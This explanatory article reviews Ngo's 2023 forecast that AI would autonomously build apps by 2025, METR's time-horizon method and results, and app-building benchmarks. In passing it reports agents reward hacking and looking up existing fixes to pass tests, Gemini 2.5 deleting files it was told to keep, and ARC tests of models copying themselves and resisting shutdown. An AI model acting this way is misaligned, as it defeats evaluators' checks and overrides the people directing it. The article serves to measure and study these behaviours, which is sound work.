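# AI systems that design, code and release software on their own: the forecasts and how they have fared

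## The 2023 forecasts and what they claimed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text, including program code. Programmers first used them to finish a line of code or draft a function. A more ambitious use is to describe a program and have the model plan, write, test, fix and release it. A model set up to work this way is called an agent. It works in steps, using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a web browser, until it marks the task as done. Its autonomy is the share of the task it carries out without a person specifying, correcting or finishing the work.

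AI agents hardly worked in the spring of 2023. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made one of the more specific forecasts of how fast that would change. Ngo posted the predictions on Twitter around the end of March and collected them in May, with the reasoning behind them, in a post called *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 neural networks would do ten things they could not yet do, including building and releasing whole apps.

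### Measuring AI in human time

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Ngo thought that a yes-or-no threshold was becoming less useful as systems improved, and proposed a scale. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. The post gives examples for each length of time:

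| Time t | Tasks on which a t-AGI would have to beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia, recognizing objects in a picture, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts, blurring part of an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, online errands, most tasks in white-collar jobs |
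| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper, running an experiment, developing a new app |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing a large program such as an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The time limit applies only to the humans. An AI system may take as long as it needs, or run in many copies, because Ngo expected the hard part to be doing a task at all. He compares AI systems with experts because most people have so little practice at coding or chess that beating "most humans" at them means little.

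Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He expected long tasks to come last because staying coherent over time is hard, even for people. As a model takes more steps, its situation becomes less like anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time. Human time caught on as a yardstick, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, credits Ngo with proposing it.

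The researcher Steven Byrnes objected in a comment on the post that measuring tasks by length ignores the kind of work involved. A person could spend a month summarizing a 10,000-page book or doing original work on a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with a laser). Byrnes expected that models would soon be able to write the summary but would never be able to do the lidar work, at least without new algorithms. On this view, coding assistants did well because most coding tasks resemble something already on the internet. Ngo agreed that models would not learn to do all one-month tasks at the same time, but he still expected the gaps to be shorter than someone without the framework would guess.

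Ngo's prediction about apps is earlier than his scale implies. He listed app development among the 1-day tasks and expected 1-hour AGI in roughly 2025, yet he predicted that AI would develop apps by the end of that year. The two predictions can be consistent, since a t-AGI has to outperform people at *most* tasks of a given length, and AI may manage some longer tasks early. Byrnes's argument suggests that apps might be among them because many ordinary apps closely resemble existing ones. Ngo also said that his predictions came mostly from intuition, with the framework as a guide.

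### Ten predictions and four exceptions

Ngo's list says that by the end of 2025 neural networks will:

1. have human-level situational awareness, which includes understanding that they are neural networks and how their actions affect the world;
2. beat any human at writing down effective real-world plans with many steps (any one person across a wide range of fields, that is, and not the best specialist in each);
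3. do better than most peer reviewers;
4. "autonomously design, code and distribute whole apps (but not the most complex ones)";
5. beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes;
6. write award-winning short stories, and publishable books of 50,000 words;
7. generate coherent five-minute films;
8. pass the tests of autonomous replication that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had run on OpenAI's GPT-4, though without being able to copy themselves out of secure servers or to avoid detection by a cloud provider that was looking for them;
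9. have had repeated romantic or sexual exchanges with 5% of American adults, by the adults' own report, and have become the object of a strong emotional attachment for 1%;
10. show clear cases of cooperating on a complex task without any training in working together.

The post also names four things that the best humans would still do better, though much more slowly: writing novels, robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days, making scientific breakthroughs, and typical manual labor. Ngo included new theorems among the breakthroughs, but expected neural networks to have proved at least one. The exception for plans over multiple days also limits the app prediction. In a comment exchange with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Ngo estimated that coherent work over multiple days was six or seven years away.

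Ngo gave one figure for the whole list, a credence above 50%. It makes most sense as a credence in each prediction separately. Ten independent predictions at 60% each have only a 0.6% chance of all coming true, so a credence above 50% in the full set would require far more confidence in each one. If the figure applies to each prediction separately, more than five out of ten should come true on average, and several misses would be consistent with the forecast. Other people soon opened prediction markets on the items.

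Ngo wrote in the post that "my actual predictions are mostly more like 2 years", which points to the spring of 2025. Ngo set the published deadline at 2.75 years because other people would judge the results by different standards. Ngo added that the forecasts did not draw on inside information from OpenAI.

### What models could do at the time

OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the Twitter thread. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that it scored 67% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. On practice exercises from the website LeetCode, it solved 31 of 41 easy ones, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was below the 5th percentile. GPT-4 could usually write a small function but rarely solved a hard problem. It could also process only a limited amount of text at once, and it did not learn from experience.

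To turn such a model into an agent, a developer adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used a scaffold that sent the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model wrote out some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold ran the command on a virtual machine, added the result to the text and sent the longer text back. This repeated until the model returned an answer or got stuck.

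AutoGPT, the best-known early scaffold for GPT-4, came out within days of Ngo's thread. Fortune (2023) wrote that BabyAGI, a similar program, could plan and automatically run a campaign to gain Twitter followers. But AutoGPT asked by default for permission before each task, according to Gizmodo's *Yo dawg, I heard you like AI…*, and people mainly used it to make lists and do simple research. An early user told Fast Company Middle East that the agents got confused and could not tell when they were going in a loop.

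ARC tested whether early versions of GPT-4, run in a simple scaffold, could earn money, set up copies of themselves and make themselves harder to shut down. This is the test in Ngo's eighth prediction. OpenAI reported that the models were ineffective. Kinniment and colleagues, from the ARC team that became METR, then tried four agents on twelve tasks, and the agents finished only the easiest. One agent was told to get a particular student's password with a phishing email, which the student had agreed to. It researched a different person with the same name and used that person's details to personalize the email.

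People graded those twelve tasks by hand. Most comparisons of AI systems instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and most software benchmarks use an automatic check, a test that a program can run to decide whether the work is correct. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) collected 2,294 real problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the project's code and the report, and has to change the code to fix the problem. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a change passes the check if it can be applied and the project's tests then pass, especially the tests that failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it. The best model in October 2023 solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45.

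The gap was just as plain for general assistants. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that require browsing, reading files and similar tasks, each with one short correct answer that a program can check. People answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. AutoGPT running on GPT-4 had disappointing results, even compared with GPT-4 without tools.

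A score of this kind depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4 at its "High" setting correctly answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions in one scaffold. In another scaffold, Claude Opus 4 answered 57.6%, at two and a half times the cost. Automatic checks also cover only what someone was able to write a test for. They can show that a booking program never gives two customers the same slot, but it is much harder to test automatically whether customers find the program confusing.

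### What the app prediction commits Ngo to

Suppose a hairdresser wants customers to book online and types two sentences about it to an AI agent. The agent chooses the screens and the database, writes and tests all the code, and puts the app on the web through a hosting account that the hairdresser opened and pays for. Two days later, the hairdresser complains that customers can book on Sundays, when the shop is closed, and the agent fixes it. Forty customers use the app. Four other hairdressers make the same request, and two of them get an app that never works. Has an AI system autonomously designed, coded and distributed a whole app?

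The AI system has certainly coded an app, and there is little doubt that the app is complete and far from the most complex. Whether it meets the rest of the forecast depends on how one interprets the wording.

"Design" can mean deciding how the software should work, which the agent did, or deciding what is worth building and for whom, which the hairdresser did. A skeptic commenting on *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, used something like the broader meaning, arguing that most of the effort in designing an app goes into reading documentation and talking to people, and that AI could not get requirements out of a manager. "Distribute" also has a narrow and a broad meaning. It can mean putting an app at a web address, which takes minutes, or it can include the different work of getting the app through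 an app store's review or finding strangers who want it. The hairdresser in the example already had customers.

The Manifold question allowed some human help in its definition of "autonomously". The AI had to write at least 99% of the code, but people could ask for changes in plain language, do 10% of the other work (setting up services, for instance) and do anything that an AI is not permitted to do, such as taking legal ownership. That rule allows the hairdresser's complaint about Sundays, though a stricter reading would not, because a person found the fault. Mialon and colleagues point out that a difference of about one percentage point in error rate can determine whether a system needs a person standing by. Even in METR's 2023 tests of autonomy, people stepped in, mostly to override the model's refusals or to deal with faults in the tools.

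The Manifold question required the app to reach some scale, for example 100,000 users, or 1,000 who pay $10 each. An app used by forty customers of a hair salon would not qualify. This condition makes the forecast depend on market demand as well as on what AI systems can do, and many competent human developers would fail to meet it.

Last, three of the five hairdressers got a working app. If one success is enough, the prediction came true with the first of them. Researchers often score agents by a similarly generous measure, which *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) defines as the probability of at least one correct result in N independent tries. For an agent that succeeds with probability p each time, that is 1 − (1 − p)^N, while the probability of succeeding every time is p^N. If p is 0.6, the agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and an 8% chance of succeeding in all five.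 The choice of standard also matters for real systems. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time.

The wording of the list settles some of this. Ngo set thresholds for other items, such as 5% of American adults or an award for a short story, but none for the app item, so the minimum number of users is the market's addition. "Autonomously" must exclude a person who repairs the code, but probably not one who opens an account or says what the app is for. The list doesn't specify how reliable the system must be, though the plural "apps", with only the most complex left out, suggests a general ability more than a single lucky run. Ngo expected the predictions to come true by about the spring of 2025 and added nine months for judges with other standards, so it seems fair to apply a fairly demanding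 reading at the December deadline.

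## Software tasks timed against human experts

Ngo's scale sorts tasks by how long they take people, but Ngo gave only examples of each length. METR has since timed paid experts on software tasks. It has AI agents attempt the same tasks and estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent fails half the time. METR's chart of these horizons against release dates became so well known that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

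Ngo put developing an app at one day of work. If that work is like METR's tasks, the horizon gives a rough date by which agents should have managed it. The two are only partly alike, because METR's tasks come with precise instructions and an automatic check, while someone who wants an app often works out what it should do along the way.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For the paper that introduced METR's method, Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine learning research that take eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps in a developer's work that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote these so it could also measure models from before 2023.

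One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes when the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast on a graphics chip. Some of the automatic checks return a score instead of a pass or fail, and for these METR sets the pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

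METR then times human professionals on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running page of results, they work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. The original paper drew on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Researchers had to estimate the time for 21 of the HCAST tasks.

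METR then tests AI agents by putting a model in a scaffold and running it on each task several times (eight in the original paper, six more recently), with limits on time and the amount of text. Staff and software look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work. Human reviewers examine the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

Last, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's estimated chance of success is

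p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR picks the values of h and β that make the agent's record of passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls with length. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, so every doubling of length, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen, multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, 2^β. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit on thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs.

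Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If an agent's 50% horizon is h and the slope of its success curve is β, its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the model has a 91% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon matters much more than the 50% horizon to someone who wants to hand over work and rarely check it.

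The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. The curve has only two parameters and cannot fit its top and bottom independently, so an improvement on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon, as METR (2026) explained in a January note. Estimates for higher success rates are even less reliable. The same curve gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds, but METR does not report 99% horizons because estimating them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

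A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to mean how long an agent can work by itself. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length also has to come from a single connected piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

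METR's experts are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At those ratios, a "two-hour" task might take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted.

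### Results from 2019 to 2026

According to the paper, first published in March 2025, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimate was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR then expanded its task set to 228 tasks and published revised estimates for 14 models in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. The table combines some of these with METR's figures for an older model and two newer ones.

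| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
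| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 16 hours or more | |

The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction that METR made in March 2026. METR's software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat and tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for 2025 models are probably somewhat high.

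At Ngo's deadline in December 2025, the best agent METR had measured could do about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. That is short of an eight-hour working day, although the confidence interval includes eight hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was more than twice as long.

Kwa and colleagues read the records of 63 failed runs to see what had improved between GPT-4 and the later model o1. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of its 31 runs, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The two sets of failures are not directly comparable, because o1 failed only at harder tasks, but they fit the general picture that agents had become better at recovering from mistakes.

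Growth has been faster in recent years than over the whole period. With the larger set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days with the old set. A doubling time of 131 days means roughly sevenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. The measured speed of progress therefore depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set, and METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

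The more serious problem was that METR was running out of hard tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as before, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and had estimated the others. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because an agent that passes most of the long tasks leaves little evidence about where it would start to fail. For this reason, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It had no estimates yet for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

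On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with new evidence from tests of public models. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

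### Tasks that need judgment

A program can check the answer to every task in the older sets. AI companies can also train models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Newsroom America credits this training with gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show, such as in choosing a new research direction.

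METR's November update included some creative tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move toward more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought that researchers needed to do much more such work.

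Designing an evaluation is more like designing an app than most HCAST tasks are, because the designer has to decide what to build, and know what users would find useful, without being given a specification. METR's staff judge evaluations more strictly than customers would judge a simple booking app, but the result still suggests that an agent able to program for many hours may need a person to tell it which program to write.

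These tasks are also expensive to grade because an expert has to read every attempt. An automatic check can score a thousand runs overnight, so there will probably continue to be less data on how well AI systems exercise judgment than on how well they write code.

### How much depends on the analysis

A time horizon is an estimate from a fitted curve, and METR and its critics have tried many other ways of calculating it. Most of these alternatives change the horizons considerably but have little effect on the doubling time.

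Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian's version allows this relationship to curve, in the same way for every model, and allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. They fitted it to part of the data, and it predicted the rest better overall than METR's approach did.

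The fitted line is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are only slightly harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This matters for the apparent speed-up since 2024. GPT-4o, released that spring, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour less than a year later. Much of that gap lies in the flat stretch, so the models may have improved less than the chart suggests. The rise from one hour to twelve does not have this problem. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself. The statistical model does not assume that growth, because it fits the horizons without using release dates.

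The human times are another weak point, because METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, while Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks as lacking usable human measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. This made the intervals for the horizons 14% wider and changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

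The table below gives the effect of several changes on the 50% horizon.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 | METR |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes | METR |
| Cap the length of every task at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10 to 15% | METR |
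| Correct for random errors in human times | The best models fall by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible | METR |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28 to 47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Suppose human times are all too high or too low by about as much as one person differs from another | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction | ErnestScribbler |

In the first row, the agent's record improves but its 50% horizon shortens because the fitted curve changes shape. Under METR's formula, success on very easy tasks is almost certain, yet agents occasionally fail at them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without the failures, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 nearly doubles, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon shrinks. The gap between the two drops from more than tenfold to about fourfold,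 nearer to the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models.

Five RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of the difference between public and private tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. The model could have seen these tasks in training because they are public, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR found the scores plausible because Opus 4.6 also did well on other problems that involve making a program faster or more accurate. Even so, a handful of tasks could move the horizon by almost five hours.

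Human completion times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too long by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, because if half the experts never finish a task, the average time of those who do makes it look easier than it is. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, states that failures were left out because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models.

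Most such errors affect all models alike. If every recorded human time were double its true length, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues made the same point about a set of tasks that happens to be unusually easy or hard for AI, and said they had more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. An error that grew with the length of the task would be worse, because it could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR assigned its strongest experts to its hardest tasks, since the recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

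METR replies that most reasonable alternatives stay within its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. One commenter on the post *how to game the metr plot* pointed to the first interval for Opus 4.5, which ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and argued that there was too little data for reliable conclusions. Another replied that many different curves fit the data and still give an exponential trend. Both seem right. The data can't distinguish a nine-hour horizon from a twelve-hour one, but no plausible error in the data would raise GPT-4's horizon from a few minutes to hours.

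Two other criticisms are about what METR chose to measure. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* objects to holding AI systems to the same success rate at every task length. People also fail more often at long tasks, so a fixed bar of 50% or 80% may come to exceed the experts' own success rate, and the trend would then understate how quickly AI is catching up with them. The post concedes that this argument calls for better human data than METR has. Another post, *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, argues that human time alone probably doesn't explain how hard a task is. Human time is also becoming impractical to measure, because each attempt requires paying an expert for days or weeks. The post proposes tracking several properties of a task, including the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to finish it.

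### Other domains and messier work

METR's headline figures cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In 2025, METR applied a similar calculation to nine existing benchmarks from several fields, using published scores and often rough estimates of human time. AI systems' time horizons on science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months, much as on METR's own tasks.

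On benchmarks where an agent has to click through websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. They were growing at about the same rate, roughly two years behind. Poor tools may have been part of the problem, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined on one of these benchmarks. The gap matters for releasing apps, which can require working through the forms and menus of a hosting service or an app store. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

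A time horizon makes no sense for some kinds of work. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, because a longer video does not require more steps of reasoning. METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field. Benchmarks cost little to run and score, so developers can easily train models to do well on them.

The tasks in METR's own set are cleaner than most programming jobs. To try to measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working and whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, and struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. But performance improved about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner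 half. If that holds for ordinary work, messiness would delay progress without stopping it. At a doubling time of 131 days, a horizon ten times shorter is about 14 months behind.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the delay is much longer and growing. Naam compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. METR had not measured the newest models, so Naam inferred their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's composite of many benchmarks. Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, but only about 12 minutes for real research work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gaps were smaller, at 33 and 41 times. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations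 of METR's chart implied.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and an 80% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Naam also lists the objection that no agent, however capable, can reach 80% if more than a fifth of the jobs employees give it are impossible or too vague to complete. Still, these problems alone seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirty times. METR does not claim that its tasks represent ordinary jobs. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can do eight hours of a professional's normal work, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It has also found that agents perform substantially worse when the grading covers the whole result instead of only what an automatic check can verify.

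Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the newest, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

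## Tests of building complete applications and finishing paid jobs

Someone who orders an app usually has no code or tests for it. SWE-bench, the set of bug reports from open-source Python projects, provides both, so the agent doesn't have to work out what the software should do, design a screen or put anything online.

### Bug fixes in existing projects

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems that was supposed to leave out the impossible ones. It became the benchmark that AI companies cite when they launch a coding model. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a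 function name that the bug report never mentions. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training.

By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026), a web agency. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% of all the problems have faulty tests, so a model at 95% must have passed more than two thirds of the faulty problems. It could have happened to write each fix the way the tests expect, but that is much easier for a model that has seen the original fix.

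Agents can also look up the answer during the test. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls this solution contamination and uses SWE-bench Verified as an example. It can also happen on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that an agent with a command line can search the project's version history for the existing fix or download the repaired code.

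A model's score on bug fixes, even if accurate, is a poor guide to whether it can build an app. Two models from early 2026, MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, differed by 2.8 percentage points on SWE-bench, which tests bug fixing, but by 42.7 points on Vibe Code Bench, where the agent has to build a web app from scratch.

### Web apps from a written request

Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and leaving the code to an AI system. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, launched Vibe Code Bench in November 2025 to find out whether this works for people who can't program. Krishnan (2025) explains in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* that the benchmark's requests had to be longer than what people usually type into such tools, so that two developers working separately could each build an app that passes every test.

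*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) has 100 requests for applications, half of them in a held-out test set that determines the published scores. The requests cover personal tools such as a habit tracker, products that a founder might launch, and internal company software such as a system for approving purchases. GPT-5 drafted the requests and the tests, and two product managers edited them. The agent gets up to five hours, a command line, a browser, and ready-made services for data storage, logins, email and payments, but it can't ask the customer questions.

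One request is for Zeeter, a small social network. Members can write posts of up to 280 characters, follow each other, and like and comment on posts, while visitors who haven't signed in can only read. In one 11-step test, the tester signs up as one member and writes a post, then signs up as a second member and likes and comments on it. The tester then returns to the first account and checks that the notifications show both. In another test, the tester enters 281 letters, which the app must refuse, and then 280, which it must accept.

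The tester is an AI agent that clicks through the finished app in a browser, so the code can be organized in any way. An app's score is the share of its tests that pass, and a model's score is the average over 50 apps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the testing at first. It agreed with human testers on 86.4% of steps, while the humans agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6%. The choice of tester matters a lot, since GPT-5.2 agreed with the humans on only 36.1%.

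In March 2026, Tran and colleagues reported results for 16 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 61.8%. The table shows how its results and those of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by type of app.

| Kind of app | Number of apps | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 61.8% | 57.6% |
| Personal tools | 12 | 76.9% | 56.6% |
| Internal company software | 16 | 49.4% | 50.7% |
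| No email or payments | 37 | 71.3% | 63.6% |
| Both email and payments | 7 | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| Hardest for the 16 models | 8 | 13.1% | 20.9% |

When an app started but failed a test, the most common reason was a missing feature (46.7% of failures), followed by problems with signing up, logging in or getting the right permissions (20.4%). Models that used the browser more to try out their own apps tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). GPT-5.2 used the browser almost three times as often per app as GPT-5.2-Codex and scored 53.5%, compared with 37.9% for Codex. In early failures that Krishnan describes, GPT-5 lost its whole five hours by starting a command that never ends, and Gemini 2.5 deleted all its work to start again, including files it had been told to keep.

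Nine months after the paper, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (December 3, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the top scorer, with 83.5%. Fable 5.2 took about 41 minutes and $22 per app. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.5% at $3.23 per app. The rise from 61.8% probably understates the progress, because Vals AI made the grading stricter in November. A test used to pass if 90% of its steps worked, and now every step has to. Vals AI also added a second AI model to throw out failures that the tester had caused, but when it regraded old apps under the new rules, all scores still fell.

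A score of 83.5% measures the share of tests passed, not the share of apps that work. Each app has nine or ten tests on average. If every test had an independent 83.5% chance of passing, only about 18% of apps would pass all of them. The true share is probably higher because failures cluster. A broken login, for example, can make almost every test of an app fail. The top five models in March averaged 55.6%. On the same assumption, fewer than 1% of their apps would pass every test, but 8.8% did.

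*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) counted complete apps. It took 15 apps from records of what people had built on Replit, a service for making apps with AI, and described each one only by what a user should be able to do. An automated tester then checked the results in a browser, and agreed with human experts on 99% of steps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct result on the first try 46% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 42% of the time. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the tasks on an expanded set of 24 apps, according to *Vibe Check* by Georgian, an investment firm that created the benchmark with Replit. The newer figure counts individual tasks, so the rise from 46% overstates the improvement.

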